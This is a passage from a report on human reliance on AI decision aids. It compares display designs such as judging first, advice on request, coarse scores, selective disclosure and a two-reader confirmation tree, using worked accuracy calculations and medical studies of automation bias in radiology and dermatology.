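They therefore estimated the weights separately for advice that was close to the expert's own estimate and for advice that was not. They used only cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points.

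| Model's estimate | Weight on expert's own estimate | Weight on model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's, and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points from the expert's | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts seem to have trusted the model more when it was close to their own mistaken view. But when the two estimates are nearly equal, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the expert followed. Excluding cases where the final estimate was right also removes every case where an expert saw the model agree with her and still corrected the error. The extra weight alone does little damage, since with a gap of ten points between expert and model, a weight of 0.60 rather than 0.43 moves the final estimate less than two points further.

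The greater danger is that experts become more confident in a wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts were more confident when the model's estimate was close to their own. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people's confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale after a recommendation that matched their judgment, but fell by only 0.09 after one that didn't. They regard this difference as confirmation bias.

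A rational person would show part of the asymmetry. Suppose a participant gives her chosen diagnosis a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, and believes that the voice is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the wrong answers. If it agrees with her, she should become 89% sure. If it disagrees, she should switch and be 73% sure of her new answer. In both cases, she should be more confident in her final answer than she was in her first. Participants who switched did end up slightly more confident, by 0.24 points.

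The participants who kept their diagnosis after being contradicted are a better test, and their confidence fell by only 0.36 points. Someone who starts out 90% sure has good reason to keep her answer, but on the same assumptions her confidence should drop to 67%, whereas agreement should raise it only to 99%. The small drop suggests that participants partly discounted advice that contradicted them. This isn't conclusive, because they may have kept their answers mostly when the reasons they heard were weak.

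When a program agrees with a doctor, how much more confident she should become depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. If she is right on 75% of yes-or-no cases and the program on 85%, and their errors are independent, they will be right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If she also makes every error the program makes, that figure falls to 83%, but a display that shows agreement looks the same in both situations.

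### Confidence in the first judgment

People who are surer of their first judgment are less likely to give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of this in 27 students, who solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw a model's answer. The screen showed the model's past accuracy, about 76%, but no score for the individual puzzle.

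*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports 206 disagreements between students and a model. Students adopted the model's answer in 81.8% of disagreements when their confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest. Each additional point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching, after controlling for whether the student's and the model's answers were right.

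This behaviour helps if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose half of a doctor's X-rays are clear and half are doubtful. She is right on 90% of the clear ones and 60% of the doubtful ones, and the program is right on 85% of each. If she keeps her answer on the clear images and takes the program's on the doubtful ones, she will be right 87.5% of the time, which is better than either of them alone. If she feels equally sure of all her answers and keeps them all, she will be right 75% of the time.

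The students were probably closer to the second case. They were right on only 37% of the puzzles before seeing the model's answer, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. Confident students resisted the model on a task that most of them found very hard.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to try to correct people's misplaced confidence in their own judgment: asking them to consider why their answer might be wrong, asking them to think of their confidence as a bet, and giving them feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. In a further experiment, calibrating people's self-confidence improved the decisions they made with a model and made their reliance on it more rational in some respects, though not in all.

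This has limited benefit because people can become better calibrated without getting better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A doctor who learns to feel 75% sure of every answer would follow an 85% accurate program on every image and be right 85% of the time, but she would miss the further gain to 87.5%.

### When judging first pays

We can calculate the effect of holding on to a first judgment for yes-or-no questions. Suppose again that a doctor is right in 75% of cases, the program is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. Each can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

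| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Doctor wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Switching can help her only in the 21.25% of cases in which she is wrong and the program is right. It can hurt her only in the 11.25% in which the reverse is true. If she never abandons an answer that the program agrees with, which is nearly what Röthlingshöfer and colleagues observed, then:

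final accuracy = 0.75 + 0.2125 × (switch rate when the program is right) − 0.1125 × (switch rate when it is wrong)

For a one-step display, the switch rates represent how often the program's output replaces the answer that she would have given without it.

Suppose a person using a one-step display switches to the program's answer in 70% of the disagreements in which the program is right and 60% of those in which it is wrong. Her final accuracy is 83.1%. With a two-step display, those rates fall to 50% and 30%. She gives up a right answer half as often, but her accuracy falls to 82.3%. The program is right in nearly twice as many disagreements as it is wrong, so the smaller drop, from 70% to 50%, affects her accuracy more.

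Over-reliance, measured over all the program's wrong recommendations, falls from 70% to 47.5% in this example. It falls by less than half because it includes the cases in which the person and the program were both wrong from the start.

Rearranging the formula gives the condition under which the two-step display improves accuracy:

(drop in switch rate when the program is wrong) / (drop in switch rate when it is right) > odds that the program is right in a disagreement

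When errors are independent, those odds are the program's odds of being right divided by the doctor's. Here they are 5.67 / 3, or 1.89. In the example, the drops were 30 and 20 percentage points, a ratio of 1.5, which is below 1.89, so judging first did not help.

The result reverses when the program is less accurate. The next table lowers the program's accuracy but keeps the doctor and all four switch rates the same.

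| Program's accuracy | Program right in disagreements | Final accuracy, one-step display | Final accuracy, two-step display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 38% | 70.6% | 75.3% |
| 75% | 50% | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| 85% | 65% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| 95% | 86% | 89.4% | 85.8% |

With these switch rates, judging first helps if the program's accuracy is below about 82%. But people would probably follow a 65% accurate program less often once they knew its record, which would shrink the benefit in the first row.

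The doctor's own skill matters as much as the program's. If a specialist is right 90% of the time and uses the 85% accurate program, the condition requires a ratio of only 0.63, and judging first raises her accuracy from 87.9% to 90.2%. A trainee who is right 60% of the time and uses the same program would need a ratio of 3.78, and judging first would lower his accuracy from 78.4% to 74.3%.

When the program is more accurate than the doctor, shared errors make the condition harder to meet. If the original doctor and the 85% accurate program were both wrong in 10% of cases rather than 3.75%, they would disagree less often, but the program would be right in three-quarters of their disagreements, raising the required ratio from 1.89 to 3. For yes-or-no questions, whichever is more accurate overall is right in more than half of the disagreements, however much their errors overlap.

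A display that made people equally more likely to keep their own answer in a disagreement, whether that answer was right or wrong, would have a ratio of 1, so it would help only people who are more accurate than the model they use. When the model is more accurate, judging first helps only if it makes people hold on to their right answers more than their wrong ones. Confidence that distinguishes between the two would have that effect.

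Judging first could also help by improving the first judgments. If the doctor's first judgments improved from 75% to 77% correct, her accuracy with the two-step display would be 83.3%, enough to make up for her stubbornness.

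## Other ways to limit the pull of a score

With a two-step display, the doctor sees the program's output on every wrist, even though she and the program agree on most of them. A hospital could instead show her the output on fewer wrists, show the score less precisely, or never show her the output. Whether one of these designs is better than a fixed delay depends mostly on what information the doctor has that the program lacks, and on whether the hospital can spare a second doctor.

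### Advice on request

If the doctor has to press a key to see the recommendation, she will usually look at the image first, and when the wrist is easy to assess, she may never see the program's answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this design and two related ones in three preregistered experiments with people recruited online in Germany. Participants looked at two photographs side by side and decided whether they showed the same man. A face-recognition program proposed "match" or "mismatch" and was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the program could be wrong but not how often, and they got no feedback.

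In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the recommendation appeared beside the faces in a one-step display, and for the other half, it appeared only if they asked. Neither display had a confidence score. People asked for the recommendation on 27% of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same with both displays. When the program was right, they did slightly worse if they had to ask. When it was wrong, they may have done slightly better, but it was wrong on only 12 of the 160 pairs, which is too few to be sure.

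People followed the recommendations they had requested more often than the ones that appeared automatically, so having to ask did not make them more critical. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked when they were undecided, and an undecided person has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. When people did not ask, they did better on the pairs the program got wrong and worse on the pairs it got right. These comparisons are only suggestive, because people chose when to ask and probably asked about the harder pairs.

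Advice on request suits work where people can tell when they need help. This condition is hard to meet in radiology, where a doctor who overlooks a fracture has no reason to ask. The clearest benefit in the experiment was that people reached about the same accuracy while looking at only a quarter of the recommendations.

The second experiment always showed its 77 participants the program's recommendation. For half of the pairs, they also saw the program's rating of how similar the two faces were at once, and for the other half they had to ask for it. The rating ran from 0% to 100%, and the program called any pair above 60% a match. The rating was not strictly a confidence score, since it did not give the chance that the recommendation was right, but a rating far from 60% suggested a clear case. This design is close to the untested display that delays only the score, except that participants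 did not have to record an answer before asking for the rating.

People asked for the rating on 13% of the pairs, and again their overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the displays. They asked more often when the recommendation was wrong (20%) than when it was right (12%), so they may have had some sense of when to doubt it. But when the recommendation was right, people who asked for the rating did worse than those who did not. Kokje and colleagues think these people asked because they were already sceptical, and that a single number without reasons did not change their minds. If so, showing a score late may do little to make people accept a correct recommendation they have begun to distrust.

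### Advice only on disagreement

In their third experiment, Kokje and colleagues no longer gave users the choice. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the one-step display and 40 with a display that asked for a first judgment. If that judgment matched the program's, the next pair appeared. Otherwise, the program's recommendation appeared without a confidence score, and the person answered again.

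After such a contradiction, people kept a correct first answer 84% of the time and an incorrect one 41% of the time. The table converts the published percentages into outcomes for 1,000 pairs.

| What happened | Program right (925 pairs) | Program wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer matched the program's, so no advice appeared | 827 | 19 |
| The program contradicted the first answer, and the person kept it | 40 | 47 |
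| The program contradicted the first answer, and the person switched | 58 | 9 |

People ended with the right answer on 932 of the 1,000 pairs, up from 883 after their first judgments. With the one-step display, they were right on about 923, and the program alone was right on 925. People clearly did better with either display than without help, but the difference between the displays could be due to chance.

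Kokje and colleagues report that when people saw advice only if it contradicted their first judgment, they rejected fewer correct recommendations than with the one-step display (40 per 1,000 pairs instead of 56) and accepted fewer wrong ones (9 instead of 21). The second comparison is misleading because it leaves out 19 pairs on which the person and the program made the same mistake, so no advice appeared. If we count those pairs, people ended with the program's wrong answer 28 times, compared with 21 times with the one-step display.

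On the pairs that the program got wrong, people were therefore more accurate when they saw its answer immediately, and the difference was statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues point out that the difference reverses if the shared mistakes are left out. But they could leave them out for only one of the displays, because the one-step display records no first judgment.

Anchoring would produce the opposite result. People's first judgments matched the program's wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 28% for answers given with the one-step display, so seeing a wrong recommendation early hardly misled them. Seeing it contradict their first judgment raised the figure from 26% to 38%. These results come from nine pairs of faces, and another nine might give different results.

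Showing advice only on disagreement works best when the user and the program rarely make the same mistake, because no advice appears to correct a shared one. Participants knew the rule, so they could still infer that the program agreed with them when no advice appeared, and a doctor would soon learn to do the same. A hospital whose program produces confidence scores could reduce shared mistakes by also asking doctors to look again when the program agrees with them but its score is low, though Kokje and colleagues did not test this.

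They recommend delayed advice where mistakes have serious consequences. They recommend immediate advice where speed matters or the program is much better than its users, because they expect delay to make people reject more correct recommendations. That expectation fits their first experiment better than their third, in which people rejected fewer correct recommendations when the advice was delayed.

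### Coarser scores

A hospital could also show the output immediately but make the score less precise, for example by displaying "above 50%" instead of "63%". *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) shows why this can help people who weigh evidence imperfectly, although losing detail can only harm someone who weighs it perfectly.

Suppose a loan specialist has read an application and, given what she has read, should approve it if a model puts the chance of repayment at 50% or more. She gives the model too little weight, so she would approve only at 65% or more. If she sees a score of 55%, she wrongly refuses the loan. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell a 55% from a 95%, so she treats the score as the average of all scores above 50%. If that average is 75%, she approves the loan.

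The same message helps a specialist who gives the model too much weight and would approve any loan with a score of 40% or higher. Shown a score of 45%, she would approve a loan she should refuse, but told only that the score is "below 50%", she refuses it because the score could be much lower. A designer can therefore use one cutoff without knowing whether each person gives the model too much or too little weight.

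Choosing where to place the cutoff is harder. Some specialists will approve a given application regardless of the message, and others will refuse it regardless. The rest follow the message, so moving the cutoff even slightly changes their decisions on applications that score close to it. For them, the best cutoff is the score at which approving and refusing have the same expected payoff.

That score depends on what each specialist thinks of each application, which the designer doesn't know. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore treat the people who follow the message as typical of everyone, and place the cut where someone who knew nothing but the model's score would be indifferent:

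cut = loss from approving a bad loan / (loss from approving a bad loan + gain from approving a good loan)

The result is approximate, because moving the cut also changes what "above" means and so who follows the message. The error is small if few people are close to changing how they respond, or if people react little to a small move in the cut. In the experiment, correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, which puts the cut at 50%. For a hospital that considers missing a fracture four times as bad as treating a healthy wrist, the same reasoning gives a cut of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

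Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the method with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who decided which simplified real applications to approve. They randomly assigned participants to see no model output, the model's numerical score, or a message saying whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants with the 50% threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the numerical score and 6 points more accurate than those without the model. They also did better than participants with the 30% and 70% thresholds, which suggests that the choice of threshold mattered, not only the simplicity of the message. Participants with the 50% threshold also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the numerical score.

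A message that a score is above or below 50% is in effect a recommendation without a confidence score, so in this experiment a recommendation alone was better than a score alone. In the income study by Behzad and colleagues, adding a score to a recommendation improved on the recommendation alone. The two results don't conflict, because no group of loan specialists saw a recommendation and a score together.

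The size of the gain is also uncertain. An even split would put only 30 people in each group, and men gained nearly four times as much from the model's help as women did. More importantly, the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so they would have done best by always following it. The 50% message closed only about 40% of the gap between the accuracy people reached with the numerical score and the best they could have achieved. Unlike those specialists, a doctor who can feel a patient's wrist has information the program lacks, and to combine that with the program's answer she needs to know whether "fracture" means 55% or 95%.

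### Selective disclosure

A designer can settle such questions by measuring how accurate people are at each level of the score. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) uses this measurement to decide which cases to leave to the model and what to reveal about the others.

The researchers asked 1,501 American adults to each judge 30 statements as true or false. The statements came from a Wikipedia-based database in which 65% of the statements are true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers corrected the calibration of its estimates. Participants saw this probability with the statement, could search the web, and learned the right answer after each judgment.

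They were right 73.5% of the time, and they would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the score. But when the score was 50%, and so no help, they were right on 62% of the statements. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

The designer can find the best policy in two steps. The first is to compare people's accuracy with the model's at each score and let the model decide wherever it is more accurate. The second is to choose between showing exact scores and vaguer ones for the remaining cases. Suppose one statement scores 40% and another 60%, and a vaguer display would show 50% for both. If people are right more often on average when they see the exact scores, the exact scores are better. The researchers found this pattern across the whole range of scores, so the best policy under their method was to show the exact score whenever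 a person decides.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or which scores lie behind it. To test the method's predictions, the researchers had new participants judge 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|
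| Model decides confident cases; people see the score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides confident cases; people don't see individual scores on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three scores (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case and see no individual scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

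When the model handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its score on the rest improved performance by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A hospital free to automate could therefore remove any anchoring by hiding the score on the wrists it leaves to doctors, with perhaps little loss in performance. When people had to decide every case, hiding the scores lowered performance by 3.5 points, but showing three broad scores worked as well as showing exact ones.

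Weakening the influence of the score would not have helped these participants on average. According to the model Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the fact-checkers' answers, people gave the score close to its proper weight but trusted their own information too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting their neglect of the score would have raised it by 0.1. Extreme scores did reduce effort, with people spending about 40% less time on a statement scored 100% than on one scored 50%, but the researchers estimate that this only slightly reduced the quality of what people found out for themselves.

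Automating the confident cases leaves nobody to catch the model's confident mistakes. This was still worthwhile in the experiment, because people who checked such cases overruled more right answers than wrong ones. But that calculation counts every error equally, and a hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to let a program dismiss a fracture by itself. The result about three broad scores is more useful to such a hospital.

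A better model further reduces the role of people. The revised paper applies the 2024 measurements of human accuracy to a leading model from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The model alone would be right on 86.4% of the statements. Accuracy would rise to 86.7% if people judged the 13.9% of statements the model was least certain about, but fall to 83.0% if people decided every case while seeing the model's score. This assumes that people would respond to a score from the newer model as they did to the same score from GPT-4o.

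#### Why the two experiments disagree about coarse scores

Replacing exact scores with coarse ones improved accuracy in the loan experiment but made no difference in the fact-checking experiment, most likely because fact-checkers could find information that the model lacked and loan specialists could not. When the model already has all of a person's information, anything that makes her follow it more often will improve her decisions, and a plain "yes" or "no" does this well. Agarwal and colleagues calculate from their own data that a message with two possible values would also be the best choice for a designer who only wanted fact-checkers to follow the model.

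Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the assumption behind the fact-checking method fails when a person's information overlaps heavily with the model's, as it did in their experiment. Among the fact-checkers, by contrast, people's judgments correlated only weakly with the model's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Designers should therefore find out how much users know that the model does not before choosing between a number and a coarse message.

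### Independent judgments and a tiebreaker

The surest way to keep a doctor from anchoring on the program's output for a wrist is to never show it to her. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a model judge each case separately. If their answers match, that answer is final; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the model's output.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets. These contain about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, recognizing faked videos and predicting rearrest. Some of the original studies gave people only a recommendation, while others added a confidence score or showed a numerical probability. Only some asked for a first judgment, so the comparison is with AI advice in general, not specifically with the two-step display.

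The researchers simulated the tree rather than having people use it. They combined the model's answer on each case with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged that case without help. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The smallest gain, on beer reviews, was too small to matter.

The gain came from cases of disagreement, which made up about a third of the total.

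| Disagreement between the first person and the model | Share of all cases | Advised person adopts the model's answer | Tiebreaker sides with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong | 13% | 20% | 53% |

Per 100 cases, the tree gains about eight right answers in the first row and loses about four in the second. The tiebreaker rejects fewer of the model's mistakes than an advised person does, but disagreements in which the model is right are more common.

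Berger and colleagues attribute the result partly to people's poor ability to tell right advice from wrong and partly to their reluctance to take any advice. Reluctance seems to matter more, judging by the averages in the table. Advised people score about 0.43 and tiebreakers about 0.48 on the researchers' scale for telling right advice from wrong, where 0 means no ability. The main difference is that tiebreakers side with the model more than twice as often, because they have no earlier answer of their own to defend. An advised person who gave up her first judgment more readily could do nearly as well as a tiebreaker.

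Always following the model might be as accurate as using the tree. On the same averages, the tree leads to the right answer in about 77% of cases, and the models alone were right in 77%, though this is a rough calculation across very different tasks. In the datasets where advised people were already more accurate than the model, the tree was more accurate still. But a hospital considering the tree to improve accuracy should compare it with the model alone as well as with advised doctors.

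#### The cost of the second person

The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so each decision took 1.2 to 1.5 human judgments on average, compared with one for an advised person. The comparison is useful to a hospital that can afford either procedure and wants the more accurate one. But it isn't a fair test of whether independence itself improves decisions, because any procedure may improve when a second person looks at the hardest third of the cases. A fairer test would give the advised side the same help, for instance by calling in a second advised doctor whenever the first overruled the program.

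A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the tree with a majority vote of three people working without a model. On six datasets, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The vote didn't include AI advice, so this result doesn't show whether a hospital would do better to use the extra judgment for a second advised doctor.

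The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the second person's errors. In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 75% of cases and the program in 85%. If all errors are independent and the second doctor is as good as the first, the tree is right 88.1% of the time and needs the second doctor in about a third of cases. By the accuracy formula for advised decisions, the first doctor reached 82% to 83% with the program's advice. However, two doctors tend to find the same images difficult. If the second doctor sided with the program as often as the tiebreakers in the ten datasets did, the tree would be right 84.1% of the time, slightly less often than the program alone.

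The second person's skill also matters. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people did better in the tree than with advice when their tiebreaker ranked in the middle or top third for accuracy. They did 1 to 3 points worse when the tiebreaker ranked in the bottom third. The tree also produced worse results than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task that people working alone got right only 51% of the time.

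The tree can't catch mistakes that the first person and the model share, and neither can a display that gives advice only when they disagree. It also doesn't use the confidence score, although a hospital could send wrists with low scores to the second doctor even when the first doctor and the program agree. A live trial might turn out differently from the simulation, because a real tiebreaker would know that she was seeing only disputed cases and might judge them more carefully or more cautiously. The tree makes most sense where individual mistakes are serious and a skilled second reader is available for about a third of the cases. A large radiology department could give the disputed images to its senior staff, but an emergency department with one doctor on duty at night would have no second reader.

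## Tests in medicine

For more than twenty years, radiologists have used programs that mark suspicious areas on an image, either while they read it or only afterwards. Medicine therefore has a longer practical record of both timings than other fields, but most of its studies tested only one, and few showed doctors a confidence score.

### Second readers and concurrent readers

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a scan that may be abnormal. The marks are recommendations about where to look, without a confidence score such as a probability of disease. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes two uses for these programs: as a second reader, whose marks the radiologist turns on only after reading the scan, or as a concurrent reader, whose marks she sees while reading. Makers had validated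 most commercial programs for one of these two uses. None had a licence to read scans first and leave the radiologist only to check the results.

Concurrent reading is a one-step display. Second reading is a two-step display only if the radiologist records her findings before turning on the marks, and the guide's definition doesn't require her to do so.

Reader studies, in which radiologists interpret stored images, usually report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reader identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. A radiologist who sees a model's marks after her first judgment and uses them only to add findings can raise her sensitivity but will tend to lose some specificity.

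*Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (2015) reports this pattern for CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for polyps. When experienced readers used CAD as a second reader, their sensitivity rose from 57.5% to 64.4%. Their specificity fell from 91.0% to 89.0%, which could be due to chance. If 100 of 1,000 patients had polyps, these changes would mean about seven more patients correctly identified and 18 more false alarms.

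False alarms matter even more in breast screening, where nearly all the women are healthy. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had been judged normal at screening, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next appointment. Taking a second look with a computer program's marks raised the share of cancers the radiologists identified from 32% to 42%, but it also raised the share of healthy women they recalled from 17% to 24%. The program placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked only 16 of the 31 cancers, so most of its marks drew attention to places without cancer.

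Less skilled readers may gain more from computer detection marks. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014), the marks raised sensitivity for breast masses from 63% to 68% among 13 residents (doctors in specialist training), while sensitivity among seven breast radiologists stayed at 73% to 74%.

*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a 2021 review of chest imaging, lists 12 studies that measured sensitivity with no program and with concurrent reading, in which the program's marks are visible from the start. Sensitivity rose in 11 and stayed the same in one. Eight of the studies also measured specificity, which rose in five and fell in three. Concurrent marks may therefore do more than lead radiologists to flag more scans, perhaps because radiologists are more willing to dismiss a doubtful shadow that the program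 hasn't marked. But the studies used different programs, diseases and readers, so they can't show that concurrent reading is more accurate than second reading.

Fewer studies compare the two methods directly. The European guide cites several in which radiologists finished sooner with concurrent marks than with second-read marks and performed only minimally worse, often on a single task. For nodules in chest CT, it describes the evidence as limited and the results as varied. On this evidence, second reading is slightly more accurate but takes longer. In the veterinary radiology experiment, where the program also showed a numerical score, recording a first judgment made no clear difference to accuracy or time.

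### What regulators and products do

In the United States, the maker of a medical image analyser has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the program improves readers' performance when they follow its instructions for use. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on detection programs, lists when readers see the program's marks ("concurrent or second read") among the factors a study should consider. A maker that tests its program only as a second reader has no evidence about showing the marks from the start. It can meet FDA's requirement without finding out which order helps more.

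In 2020, the FDA placed several kinds of analyser, including those for mammograms, in Class II, its middle risk category, where makers can apply through a premarket notification. Under the guidance, makers can run field tests in real clinics, but these may be impractical for a rare disease because they would need too many patients. This helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from reader studies.

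Some mammography products turn their output into a recommendation. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a commercial system that classed each exam as positive or negative and put markers on the image. Other products give each exam a numerical risk score, which a clinic can use to decide how many radiologists should read it. A radiologist may then never see the score, but she can guess that it was high if she knows the exam went to two readers.

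### Wrong suggestions shown with the image

Many doctors follow a program's wrong output when they see it from the start. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested category, without a confidence score, that supposedly came from an AI system but was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

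Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested a numerical score. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases and asked them to choose a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Each report came with a percentage risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. Each case had two versions, and each resident saw only one. In one version the percentage fitted expert opinion, and in the other it was off by 33 to 80 points.

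| Doctors | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: residents in years 1 to 3 | 77% | 45% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: residents in years 4 and 5 | 91% | 89% |

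Experience protected doctors in both experiments, but much more in one than in the other. Wrong percentages barely harmed the decisions of the senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. The very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The junior residents' most worrying errors were in cancer cases, where they chose the right next step 92% of the time when the AI's estimate was accurate but only 48% when it was misleading.

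In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) news article, Dratsch suggests that showing the probability of each output could reduce the bias. The junior residents saw a probability and it misled them, but the researchers had made those numbers wrong on purpose. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a score that falls when the program is unsure.

Neither experiment isolates anchoring. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so deferring to the next one may have been reasonable, as in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues. Both experiments also compare right output with wrong output, rather than comparing either with unaided reading, so some of the gap must come from right suggestions helping doctors.

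*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids the second problem, because its nine readers also judged the same 20 brain scans without AI. The program showed its results as marks on the scan. When it marked something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it was 63% both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but they show that false marks changed what less experienced readers concluded.

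This effect may also occur with human advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a written diagnosis and no confidence score. Two of the diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers randomly told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label did not affect accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the internal and emergency medicine physicians got both of the misleading cases wrong.

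Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have anchored their participants and led them to look for features that fitted it. They also point out that physicians normally review a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, an order that a one-step display reverses. Neither their experiment nor the other three varied this order, and all four took place outside live care.

### Dermatologists who judged first

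Doctors who record a first judgment can have the opposite problem. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists assess 24 pictures of skin lesions online. For each picture, they set a slider between 0 ("definitely benign") and 100 ("definitely malignant"), then saw a simulated AI's score on the same scale and could move the slider. Every participant used this two-step display. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions.

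When their first judgment was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologists corrected themselves in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When their first judgment was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 86% of cases (487 of 569). The paper's published counts give the following accuracy.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment correct | 67% | 51% | 64% |
| Final judgment correct | 70% | 44% | 65% |

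The dermatologists would have been right on 79% of the lesions if they had followed the AI every time. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point out of a possible 15, so on average they relied on the AI far too little. More experienced dermatologists relied on it slightly less, but the gain in accuracy was about as small for those with up to five years' experience as for the rest.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates how stubborn the dermatologists were, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 25 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken much of the advice, but she still counted as not having corrected her error.

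The AI's scores also did not help the dermatologists decide when to follow its advice. The researchers placed each score at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so the AI's apparent confidence was always 75% to 85%. The scores were well calibrated overall, because the AI was right 79% of the time, but they did not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Comparing these results with the mammography experiment can't show whether judging first prevents over-reliance, because the two tasks differ in too many other respects. The dermatologists kept most of their correct answers, whereas the radiologists seem to have given in to wrong suggestions. Yet on the lesions the AI got wrong, the dermatologists ended up right 44% of the time, close to the 46% for very experienced radiologists. Only the first judgments show that most of the dermatologists' errors were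 their own. The mammography figures can't be separated into errors the radiologists would have made anyway and errors the AI caused.

### An AI as first or second opinion

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a randomised trial that compared the two orders. In remote sessions of about an hour, 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they had to name three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

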